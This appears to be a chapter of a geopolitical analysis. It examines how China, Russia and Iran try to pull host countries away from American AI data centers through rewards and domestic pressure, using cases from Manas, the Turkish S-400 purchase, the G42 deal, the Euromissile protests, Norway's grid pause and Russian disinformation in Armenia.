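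An AI host could not count on such help. Australia might accept losses to protect Japan's security, but it would have less reason to give up iron ore exports to defend Malaysia from Chinese punishment over an American company's data center. Hosts also compete with one another, and a government that expects to gain from its neighbor's refusal is an unreliable partner in retaliation. The Philippine ambassador to Washington warned in August that Vietnam, Malaysia or Indonesia might win the Pax Silica project if Manila failed to deliver, according to Guancha.

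The response to Japan's troubles has also been modest. By June the most visible joint measure was a pledge by Group of Seven members to rely on no single country for more than 60 percent of their rare earths by 2030. The pledge may reduce China's leverage in the long run, but it does not punish Beijing or help a Japanese factory that needs dysprosium this year.

The cost to China restrains it more in some markets than in others. China kept buying Australian iron ore throughout the dispute because its steel mills could not easily replace it. But South Korea's losses over THAAD were almost eight times China's, by the Hyundai estimate. Export restrictions cost China little at first, but they encourage customers to recycle and find other suppliers, so later restrictions may work less well. While the truce with Washington lasts, pressuring a host over one data center would also risk China's relief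 from American tariffs.

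## What rivals offer hosts, and what the United States offers back

A rival can also offer a host rewards for turning away American AI compute. The host weighs those rewards against what it would lose from the United States, taking into account how likely each side is to deliver. The rival's influence therefore depends on what the United States offers. A shipment of Chinese chips would be valuable to a country that cannot buy Nvidia's, but worth much less to one that can.

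A host can often accept offers from both the United States and a rival. Malaysia, for example, hosts American and Chinese cloud companies and wants to keep both. A rival's reward displaces American compute only if someone forces the host to choose. The rival can do this by offering the reward only if the host refuses American compute, or Washington can do it by punishing the host for accepting the rival's offer.

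### The bidding for Manas

The United States ran an air base at Manas airport, outside the Kyrgyz capital, to supply its war in Afghanistan. In February 2009, on a visit to Moscow, President Kurmanbek Bakiyev announced that he would close it. On the same day, Russia promised Kyrgyzstan a $2 billion loan, most of it for a hydroelectric dam, and a $150 million grant. Russian officials denied that they were paying for the closure. The Kyrgyz parliament voted 78 to 1 to close the base, and the government gave the Americans six months to leave.

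The American forces stayed under a June 2009 agreement between the United States and Kyrgyzstan that renamed the base a transit center and raised the rent from $17.4 million a year to $60 million. The United States added about $117 million for the airport and aid programs. Russia had already paid the grant and $300 million of the loan, but it held back the $1.7 billion for the dam. Bakiyev had collected money from both sides, but he lost power in an uprising in April 2010, days after Russia raised the duties on its fuel exports to Kyrgyzstan. How much the duties contributed to his fall is disputed.

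Almazbek Atambayev, who became president in 2011, refused to extend the base agreement past July 2014. In 2012 Russia agreed to write off nearly $500 million of Kyrgyz debt and again promised to finance dams. The last American troops left in June 2014. Washington had less reason to outbid Russia this time, because it was withdrawing most of its forces from Afghanistan and had arranged to use an air base in Romania. Russia never provided the money for the dams, and Kyrgyzstan canceled the agreements in 2016.

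On paper, Russia's first bid was worth almost 36 times the new annual rent, but it lost to the American offer, which the host could expect to receive every year. When Russia later succeeded, falling American demand probably mattered as much as Russian money. A rival bidding against American AI data centers cannot count on a similar fall in demand while American companies are short of buildings with enough power.

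### The S-400 sale to Turkey

Turkey ordered Russian S-400 air defense missiles in 2017 for about $2.5 billion, and Russia lent it more than half the price. In December 2018 the United States offered its Patriot system for up to $3.5 billion, but Turkey also wanted a share of the technology and better financing. The first S-400 parts arrived on July 12, 2019. Five days later the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter program, arguing that the Russian system could gather data on the aircraft. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 F-35s. In December 2020 the United States also imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms procurement agency.

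Wallsh and colleagues count the sale as a success for reward wedging. Russia did not have to ask Turkey to give up anything, because American law and worries about the F-35 forced Turkey to choose between the jet and the purchase. Still, Turkey remained in NATO and American forces remained at Incirlik air base. Russia had also coerced Turkey before the sale. It restricted Turkish trade and tourism after Turkish jets shot down a Russian bomber in November 2015, and began lifting those measures only after President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan expressed regret the following June.

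Chinese AI chips could cause a similar quarrel. In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C chip anywhere in the world might violate American export rules. If Washington enforced that warning by cutting off Nvidia chips to a host that had bought a few thousand Ascends, the host would lose American compute through an American decision, and a small Chinese sale could do disproportionate damage.

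### How many chips China can offer

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has offered only small quantities abroad. Its best-documented bid went to the Egyptian government in 2026. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei proposed to supply 2,008 chips within a year, 1,408 to train models and 600 to run them. Together they would do about as much work as a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Huawei had approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 with similar quantities, but by late August 2026 there was no confirmed sale.

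Washington authorized up to 35,000 Nvidia chips for G42 in November 2025, on the order of a hundred times the compute Huawei offered Egypt. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* compares specifications that show the difference per chip. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, measured here at the 8-bit precision common in AI.

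| Chip | Release | Peak speed (petaflops) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 4 | 141 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 10 | 279 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 144 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 288 |

The two Nvidia speeds were probably calculated with sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the count, so the real gap may be about half as wide. Huawei compensates by linking more chips, which takes more electricity. That is less of a drawback in the Gulf, where energy is cheap, than in most of Europe.

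Supply is the harder limit on what Huawei can offer. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, though it supplies limited volumes to some countries. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is 80 times the number of chips in the Egyptian offer. Huawei has also raised the chip's price by 60 percent.

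Beijing could still tell Huawei to serve a foreign government ahead of Chinese customers. A few thousand Ascend chips would handle a ministry's confidential data, and a government that distrusts American law might prefer them. But they would not fill a campus like Abu Dhabi's. For now, a host that replaced American chips with Chinese ones would lose most of its AI program.

### Chinese tenants, markets and models

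China has more to offer hosts as a customer. Alibaba Cloud runs six data centers in Malaysia and opened the latest on November 19, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that data centers abroad would provide about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026. Three quarters of those sites are in Southeast Asia.

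But much of the computing power these tenants rent comes from American chips, so Washington can take the business away. Under the November 16 rule, data centers that supply these tenants on a large scale have 90 days to obtain licenses, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Analysts quoted there expect demand in Malaysia to shift toward American customers. China could replace the lost business only by having its companies bring Chinese chips, which are scarce.

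China can also offer access to its markets. In 2025 it offered to drop tariffs on goods from the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations, including Egypt, and signed an expanded free trade agreement with Southeast Asia. Neither requires a government to refuse American data centers. There is no public record of China attaching that condition to a loan or trade concession, although the market access it withdrew from South Korea and Australia would be valuable enough to bargain with.

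Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry* describes such models, including DeepSeek's, as equally effective for many uses and considerably cheaper than American ones. They work poorly as a reward for rejecting American compute, because China cannot easily withhold them from a host that keeps its American data centers. The models also run on Nvidia chips, so if an Emirati ministry switched from OpenAI to DeepSeek, OpenAI might lose a customer while the American compute stayed in place.

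### What Iran can offer

Iran has no chips to sell, but it can offer its own restraint, which neither Washington nor Beijing can supply. There is no public record of Tehran promising any Gulf state safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz in return for that state refusing AI companies. The closest it has come is the assurance implied in Ghalibaf's October demand.

Safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz would be worth most to Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, which depend on it for their seaborne energy exports but have the least compute to refuse. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have most of the Gulf's data centers, can send part of their oil by pipeline to ports outside the strait, though they would still want it open for other cargo, including servers and building materials.

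A host could verify passage through the strait more easily than a promise not to attack, because Iran could grant it ship by ship and the host would know within days whether Iran was keeping its side of the deal. But the host would be making a concession for something it used to have without one, and it could expect another demand once it had met the first. Iran could also close the strait again within hours, while a host that had expelled an American company might need years to get it back. A cautious host would therefore offer something equally easy to withdraw, such as a pause in new permits.

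### How Washington drew the UAE away from Chinese suppliers

The United States carried out the most successful recent wedge of this kind. G42, an Emirati AI company, used Huawei equipment and held a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides. It disposed of the equipment and the stake in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion and took a seat on the board. In a broader bargain in 2025, the Emirati government agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

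This was disalignment in Crawford's sense, because the UAE reduced its cooperation with China in one field without turning against China. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that backs G42, still invests in China. The break may not be complete even in AI. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei still worried American officials after the deal.

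Washington succeeded mainly because it controlled something the UAE wanted badly and could not buy in quantity anywhere else. Its demand was also narrow, covering AI companies' suppliers and shareholdings but not Emirati oil sales to China. Compliance was also fairly easy to check. In February 2026 G42 proposed to track its chips cryptographically and verify who uses them. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said this could give American officials "total transparency" about improper access to the company's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

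The bargain also contained a threat. Since 2023 American companies had needed a license to ship their best AI chips to the UAE, so the reward was largely relief from an American restriction. On Yin's scale, the bargain therefore mixes coercion and accommodation. The case supports Crawford's view that rewards work when the divider has reward power, but also shows that a divider can create some of that power by first withholding what the target wants.

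Washington was slow to deliver chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, on strict security and reporting conditions (Commerce Department, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*; Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). That was enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. By July 2026, only a first batch had reached G42, according to Just Security.

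A host with a good alternative might have gone back to China during that wait. The UAE had none, so it could only complain. In return for being allowed to buy the chips, it also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Most of the money has therefore gone from host to patron, unlike at Manas, where the patron paid to use the host's land. This is a fair indication of how scarce the chips were.

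### What the July 2026 rule changed

On July 14, 2026, the US Commerce Department published an export rule that had taken effect four days earlier. The rule removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face restrictions because of concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology, and added it to Country Group A:5, which contains Washington's closest export control partners. This made the UAE eligible to receive many military and dual-use goods without individual licenses.

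The terms for AI chips are narrower. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets only listed buyers receive them without a license. These buyers are Emirati government agencies, G42, G42's cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. Moving the UAE out of its old country group would have ended the enforcement of chip licensing for every buyer there, so the Commerce Department added a clause to preserve that enforcement.

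G42 and Core42 will lose their status after April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies or win a new approval. The rule does not define an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know whether incorporating in an American state would be enough. G42 held exploratory talks in the summer about selling a majority stake to American investors.

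### Whether generosity weakens the patron

Just Security argues that the administration gave away control over compute, one of its most valuable assets, for very little. Before July, Commerce could attach conditions to each license, such as limits on remote access by Chinese users, but a sale without a license carries no such conditions. The article also notes that the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible new concessions on China or Russia.

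Its account overstates the change by describing state-backed Emirati companies as free to buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. The rule lists only two Emirati companies and gives them nine months. Commerce also issued it as a final rule without asking for public comment, and could presumably withdraw it the same way. Washington can tighten access quickly too, since the November restrictions began requiring licenses for chip shipments three days after they were announced.

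The expiry date on G42's approval may have let Washington target its threat to withhold chips more precisely, because the eight American companies' approvals have no end date. If Washington let G42's approval lapse, Amazon or OpenAI could keep importing chips to the UAE, but G42, the Emirati champion, could not. Washington would no longer have to choose between punishing the host and keeping American companies supplied, though Stargate UAE would need a new arrangement if G42 owns its chips, as Epoch AI believes.

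The objection is stronger for chips that have already arrived. Washington cannot recall them, and G42 has a strong incentive to import as many as it can before April. The chips last three to six years, so they would let G42 resist American pressure for some time. Withholding licenses therefore works well to stop a host from expanding but gives Washington little control over the chips the host already has. A host that wanted to expel American tenants would do best to wait until it had filled its own data halls with chips.

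Using the threat would also put American interests at risk. EnterpriseAM points out that Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, both shareholders in G42, have influence in Washington, and that Emirati money supports American AI companies. Forcing G42 into American ownership could also damage the relationship because G42 sells "sovereign AI," computing that governments can use under their own political and legal control, and an American owner would have to answer American warrants for customer data. Other hosts might conclude that accepting American chips eventually means losing their own companies, and China would gladly encourage that belief.

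### American security commitments

Washington also offers Gulf hosts protection, but it has promised them less than it promises treaty allies. It designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, which brings closer military cooperation and arms sales but no promise to defend the country. A 2023 agreement with Bahrain provides for consultation if Bahrain is attacked. Saudi Arabia signed a strategic defense agreement with the United States in November 2025.

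The United States has given its most firmly worded assurance to Qatar. After Israel bombed a target in Doha in September 2025, Trump signed an executive order saying that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. Critical infrastructure could well include a large data center. But a later president could revoke the order unilaterally, and it lacks the Senate approval that a defense treaty requires.

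None of these commitments kept Iran from attacking the hosts in 2026. Iran was already at war with the United States, so the threat of American retaliation deterred it much less. Chips are therefore a more dependable reward than protection, because Washington can ship them once it decides to, while the success of air defense also depends on what Iran does.

Washington has begun to link the two rewards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which announced the July rule, credited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE therefore received better access to chips partly because it supported the war. There is no sign that Washington has done the reverse and offered air defenses only to countries that accept American data centers.

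### How hosts use one side against the other

A host can benefit from a rival's attention without intending to leave its patron. In September 2026, Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit (nearly $500 million) government cloud, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Malaysia would have been the first foreign government known to officially choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. On November 18, Washington offered $50 million toward the same project. Malaysia will still decide on the design and suppliers, and its own law will govern the data, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*.

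The offer came two days after the new license requirements, so Washington was using both a reward and a restriction to bind Malaysia in the same week. The reward would cover about a tenth of the project, but the restriction could cost Malaysia far more. In the worst case modeled by the Malaysian bank CIMB, data centers would be disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction would be delayed, lowering Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The country's second finance minister said of the rules, "We will comply," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

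Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has been careful to comply without choosing a side. He told the South China Morning Post that Beijing was easier to deal with than Washington, according to The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026), but he also said he was open to joining the American-led Pax Silica. Malaysia already belongs to a Chinese-led organization for AI cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* reports that Anwar told parliament on December 1 that he would accept American conditions on American companies but reject any that kept Chinese companies from investing.

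Egypt has gained less so far. Huawei's bid prompted the State Department to start assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, but elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public evidence of a formal American offer a month later. Egypt had meanwhile signed a declaration with Xi Jinping on cooperation in data centers and chips, and met American developers during the same visit. Its communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia, though iAfrica's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* notes that the memorandum included no commitment to supply hardware.

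The UAE used a rival's pressure differently. Its officials complained about American delays but publicly promised to stay, and they could point to the damage their country had suffered as an American partner. The July rule followed, so Iran's attacks may have helped the UAE get the chips that Iran wanted it to refuse. There are other possible reasons. Washington had promised access in 2025, and according to Just Security, financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner may have helped.

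Bargaining of this kind can go wrong for both sides. The patron cannot easily tell a bluff from a real intention to leave, because both begin with the same meetings and announcements. Kyrgyzstan even passed a law to close Manas before it settled for more rent. Turkey may also have hoped to use the Russian offer to get a better price for Patriots, but it ended up with the Russian missiles and without the F-35. A host that buys Chinese chips mainly to impress Washington runs the same risk.

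So far, the United States has not made better offers to hosts that were more likely to defect. Egypt and Malaysia both seriously considered Huawei, but Egypt has received no known formal offer and Malaysia received $50 million. The UAE, which had already given up its Chinese suppliers, received the best terms of the three. Washington seems to have been motivated more by Emirati investment and wartime support than by fear of losing a host to China, although the talks with Egypt and Malaysia are only months old.

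## Pressure through domestic politics in Europe and Asia

A rival using subversive wedging tries to influence the people inside a host country who affect whether a data center goes ahead, such as voters, local councils and members of parliament. Wallsh and colleagues take their definition of subversion from the political scientist William Wohlforth's *Realism and great power subversion* (2020), which defines it as statecraft designed to influence a target's domestic politics directly, in a way that harms the target's foreign policy interests. Subversion either weakens the target or moves its policy away from what its government intended.

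Wohlforth's account requires a change that would not have happened, or would not have mattered, without the outsider. This is hard to establish when many local people already want the same thing. The requirement of harm is also hard to apply to data centers, because a town that turns away a noisy building with few jobs may be better off, even if a foreign government had hoped for that result.

Wohlforth told an audience at Dartmouth College that states attempt subversion because a small effort might shift a whole country's policy (The Dartmouth, *Jiang political economy project hosts great power subversion lecture*, 2025). In his article, he expects more subversion against weaker states, and most AI hosts are weaker than Russia or China. But he finds that subversion between great powers has large effects only under limited conditions.

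Open societies are exposed to this pressure because they decide on large buildings in public and in stages. Residents can object at a hearing, appeal a permit or vote out a council, which gives a rival far more openings than it would have in Abu Dhabi. Asya Walters of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal thinks a community has a good chance of stopping even a $10 billion project, because operators spend heavily before they have permission (The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*). A rival may only need to delay a project, and others have usually begun opposing it already.

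Openness also makes interference easier to expose. In 2018 Greece agreed to settle its dispute with its northern neighbor over the name Macedonia, in a deal that would let that country join NATO. Many Greeks sincerely opposed it. The Greek government accused Russian diplomats of trying to bribe officials and encourage protests, and expelled two of them. Parliament ratified the agreement in January 2019 by 153 votes to 146. The vote was close enough that a little foreign help for the opponents could have changed the result, but the scandal had made such help embarrassing.

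### The Soviet campaign against the Euromissiles

The largest attempt to turn host countries against an American system took place in Western Europe between 1979 and 1983. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On December 12, 1979, NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in five countries starting in 1983, which gave the Soviet Union four years to persuade the hosts to refuse them. West Germany would receive all 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the 464 cruise missiles would go to West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. NATO also offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons.

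In October 1979, before NATO had decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced in East Berlin that he would withdraw 20,000 troops and 1,000 tanks from East Germany. He offered to reduce Soviet medium-range missiles if NATO deployed none, and warned West Germans that hosting the American missiles would put them in greater danger. In 1982 he announced a freeze on new SS-20 missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union. That December his successor, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only 162 missiles in Europe, as many as Britain and France had together. Washington refused because the Soviet Union would have kept those missiles while the United States deployed none.

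The threats continued alongside the offers. In July 1983 Andropov told the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, that if the missiles came, Germans in East and West would have to look at each other through a palisade of missiles.

The Soviet bloc also supported the protests. East Germany financed the West German Communist Party and a small party called the German Peace Union. The Peace Union helped organize the Krefeld Appeal, a petition with several million signatures against the missiles. The East German secret police supported Generals for Peace, a group of retired officers from NATO countries. In 1981 Denmark expelled a Soviet embassy officer over secret dealings with a Danish peace activist.

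The demonstrations were among the largest in postwar Europe. About 300,000 people marched in Bonn in October 1981, and about 550,000 in The Hague two years later. But parties that supported deployment won the 1983 elections in West Germany and Britain. Helmut Kohl won in March, although Moscow had made clear that it preferred the Social Democrats, and Margaret Thatcher won in June against a Labour Party that opposed the cruise missiles.

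The first cruise missiles reached Britain on November 14, 1983. The West German parliament approved deployment on November 22 by 286 votes to 226. The first Pershings arrived the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. Italy and Belgium had both received missiles by March 1985.

Of the five countries due to host the missiles, only the Netherlands had received none by the time the United States and the Soviet Union banned the whole class in 1987. Its government had postponed the decision in 1984 and agreed to deployment in November 1985. The Dutch delay was the closest the campaign came to keeping missiles out of a host, but it had strong domestic causes, above all a peace movement led by the churches. Moscow eventually got the American missiles out of the other four countries by negotiating with Washington and giving up its own SS-20s.

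Historians disagree about how much of the protest Moscow controlled. Gerhard Wettig argued in 2009 that Soviet and East German officials had guided much of the campaign through West German communists, who were few but well organized. Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann replied in 2012 that Wettig gave too little weight to the activists' own reasons. Lawrence Wittner also describes the movement as largely independent. Many activists opposed the Soviet SS-20 missiles too, and Soviet officials attacked them for treating the two sides alike. There is good evidence of secret funding, but it doesn't show that the marches would have been much smaller without the money.

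National parliaments voted publicly on the missiles, and a refusal would have damaged the alliance. A county council or grid operator can stop a data center without anyone in Washington considering it disloyal, so a rival might need to apply less pressure, but it would be harder to tell whether that pressure had made any difference.

### Why people object to data centers

The most common objection is electricity use. Euronews' *Could Europe's AI boom drive up your energy bills?* (2026) reports that new data centers could add as much electricity demand in Europe as all of Spain. Schmidt and Joyner warn in *Europe's data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold* (2026) that the planned projects could cancel out gains from renewable energy. Residents also object to the water and land the sites use. Olivier Darmouni of the French business school HEC Paris told The News International that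 the local benefits are very low and the local costs high, and that the dominance of American operators could strengthen the European reaction.

European governments have another concern about American operators, which they usually call digital sovereignty. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies control, even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 percent of the European cloud market that year, and European providers held about 15 percent. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a 180 million euro tender for cloud services that meet its own sovereignty standards.

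This worry is mainly about who controls the servers, so a government can act on it without refusing a data center. A French company that runs Nvidia chips in France would satisfy many critics of American cloud providers, though Washington could still cut off its supply of chips. European officials also want more computing capacity. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft that reflects this aim. American companies are therefore more likely to lose government contracts over sovereignty than to have their sites closed.

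### Projects that hosts have blocked or slowed

Public opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of data center investment in Europe, compared with roughly $77 billion in the United States, according to STL Partners research cited by The News International. These figures include delays as well as cancellations.

In the biggest recent decision, Norway's grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving capacity for new data centers on November 9, 2026, until at least August 2027. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* reports that data centers had asked for about 34 gigawatts, while Norway's peak demand is about 25. Only 0.8 gigawatts were connected, and another 4.2 had reserved capacity. Statnett also feared that sudden changes in the sites' power use could destabilize the grid, according to TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway, but we can’t have all types*.

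The Norwegian pause temporarily caps capacity at the about 5 gigawatts already connected or reserved. It holds up nearly 29 gigawatts of further requests, though developers would never have built many of those. Connected sites can keep operating, and projects with reserved capacity keep their place but still need Statnett's approval before they connect. Even so, the pause has put far more capacity on hold than Iran's threats are known to have done in the Gulf.

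The Norwegian government also plans a licensing system that favors data centers serving defense, emergency services, health care, mobile networks and finance. This could put an American AI company at a disadvantage without mentioning its nationality. In October the Norwegian Technology Council, a public advisory body, reported that foreign companies own 90 percent of the country's data center capacity and that the sites create few jobs once built, according to ServerNews.

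Other European governments have acted for similar reasons. Denmark adopted an emergency grid plan in October that prioritizes critical infrastructure and gives most data centers little chance of connecting quickly. Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites, according to The News International. In Ireland, where data centers use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, the energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new ones must provide generating or storage capacity to match their demand.

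In Asia the disputes have been more local. By mid-August 2026, residents of Seoul's Geumcheon district had protested for 172 days to have one building permit revoked. In July officials announced that proposed sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 meters, although the South Korean government had just made AI data centers an investment priority. The Malaysian state of Johor said in November 2025 that it had stopped approving the types of data center that use the most water for cooling.

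None of these governments gave American ownership as its reason. The rules also apply to the rivals' own companies, such as TikTok, which rents data center space in Norway.

### Who has amplified the opposition

Most of the evidence of foreign influence concerns debates inside the United States. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans on X and posted comments and cartoons blaming data centers for high electricity bills. OpenAI attributed the accounts to China partly because the operators wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and uploaded reports about their work. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of a scale of how far such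 operations spread.

Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, said "The debate existed already," according to KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports on roughly 200 more accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm, which also addressed Americans.

Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, or about four a day. Alethea, which sells this kind of monitoring, calls American opposition to data centers real and homegrown. When Richards (2026) asked about the effects of the coverage for *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Alethea replied that it had not tried to measure them. Richards found that most of the coverage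 repeated accurate reporting by American news organizations.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reaches a similar conclusion about China. But he mentions one possible exception: a few activist groups that are funded by a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party and have helped block data centers in one or two places.

The clearest case among host countries is Armenia, where the American-Armenian company Firebird opened a data center in Hrazdan on August 8, 2026. The first phase cost about $500 million and has 6,144 Nvidia chips, which Firebird could import only under an American export license. Armenia has been moving away from Russia, its traditional protector, and the US government has treated the project as part of that shift. Vice President JD Vance announced the second phase during a visit in February.

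Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026) documents three fake news items about the site published in the weeks before it opened. On June 24 a video on an imitation TechCrunch website warned that a major earthquake could strike the area. On June 30 an imitation Gizmodo article claimed that power failures could ruin the investment. On July 7 a video that appeared to come from the Iranian military threatened to attack the site for helping American forces find targets, though Iran had made no such threat.

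Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, judges it very likely that the fakes came from a Russian network known as CopyCop or Storm-1516. The fake TechCrunch site shared code with the network's earlier sites, and accounts already associated with the network spread all three items. The Gnida Project independently attributed the first video to the network, and Alethea attributes the first two fakes to it. *Gizmodo Did NOT Publish Article About $4 Billion Firebird Datacenter In Armenia* (Malashenko, 2026) confirmed that Gizmodo had never published the second item. Several organizations have linked the network to the Russian state. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns by the network against Armenia.

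The first video reached few people, but the Iranian one had more than 1.6 million views, more than 1.4 million of them from a single post. Both figures are worldwide, so they don't show how many Armenians saw or believed the video.

In October Alexei Shevtsov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, openly attacked the data center. He said that Western intelligence agencies could use it against Russia and Iran, that Americans could read Armenian government data stored there, and that ordinary Armenians would face power shortages (Interfax's *В Совбезе заявили, что новый дата-центр в Армении может использоваться против России*). He also said Armenia did not need the site because a data center owned by the Russian company Rostelecom already met the country's needs (Soha's *Trung tâm dữ liệu AI mới tại Armenia*). Firebird replied that its export license allows only civilian use (PAN.am's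 *Firebird AI denies Russian claims about intelligence activities*).

Shevtsov's warning about electricity had some basis. Firebird plans to expand to 300 megawatts by the end of 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Vedomosti's *Совбез указал на риски от работы американского дата-центра в Армении*. That is nearly a quarter of Armenia's peak winter demand of 1.3 gigawatts.

The best-known Russian threats against sites elsewhere in Europe concern military bases. In November 2024 Russia's foreign ministry called the American missile defense base at Redzikowo, Poland, a priority target. Earlier that year Vladimir Putin had threatened to respond in kind if the United States stationed long-range missiles in Germany. These threats show that Moscow still tries to frighten hosts of American weapons, but they don't show whether it would do the same to hosts of American data centers.

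### Telling a wedge from a domestic choice

A rival has successfully driven a wedge if it wanted the host to refuse or restrict American compute, it acted to bring this about, the host changed its decision, and the host would probably have decided otherwise without the rival's action. An investigator can look for evidence of each condition separately, such as a foreign demand for the first. The last condition is Wohlforth's, and it is usually the hardest to meet.

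If the attribution to Russia is right, the fakes in Armenia were part of a foreign attempt at a wedge, which has so far failed. A senior Russian official also came close to making a demand when he said publicly that Armenia did not need the data center, though he did not tell the government to close it. The Armenian government has not changed its decision. The minister responsible dismissed the Russian claims, and Firebird still plans to expand. The site opened about a month later than planned, but such delays are common in construction, and nobody has linked this one to the fakes.

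Norway is the reverse case, in that the government did change its policy but no foreign demand or campaign behind the change is publicly known. The requests for power exceeded national peak demand, and Rystad Energy notes that Britain, Germany and Denmark have also tightened their connection rules since 2025. Norway would very probably have paused new connections even if the United States had no rivals. On the public evidence, this was a domestic choice, even if officials in Moscow or Beijing were pleased by it.

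The test can miss a covert campaign that succeeds. A government that secretly pays activists has no reason to announce a demand, so the absence of one cannot rule out subversion. Investigators would then need stronger evidence of the action itself, such as payments or instructions. A close vote would also be hard to judge. If a council rejected a data center by one vote after a foreign campaign, no one could be sure whether the campaign changed the result.

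### The danger of blaming foreigners

Investors and officials in the United States have accused opponents of data centers of having foreign backing, without good evidence. In May 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in a huge data center in Utah, claimed to have irrefutable proof that local organizers were working for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit, as Richards recounts. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the same month that "foreign-sourced dark money" was behind some of the opposition. But in a March Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their area. In *Whose AI?*, Roth (2026) warns that officials and companies can use reports of foreign influence to dismiss these opponents.

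A host government that treated people worried about their electricity bills as foreign agents could end up helping its rival, which would get credit for a movement it did not create. Soviet support for the peace movement caused a similar problem in the 1980s, because supporters of the missiles could point to the communists among the marchers and ignore everyone else.

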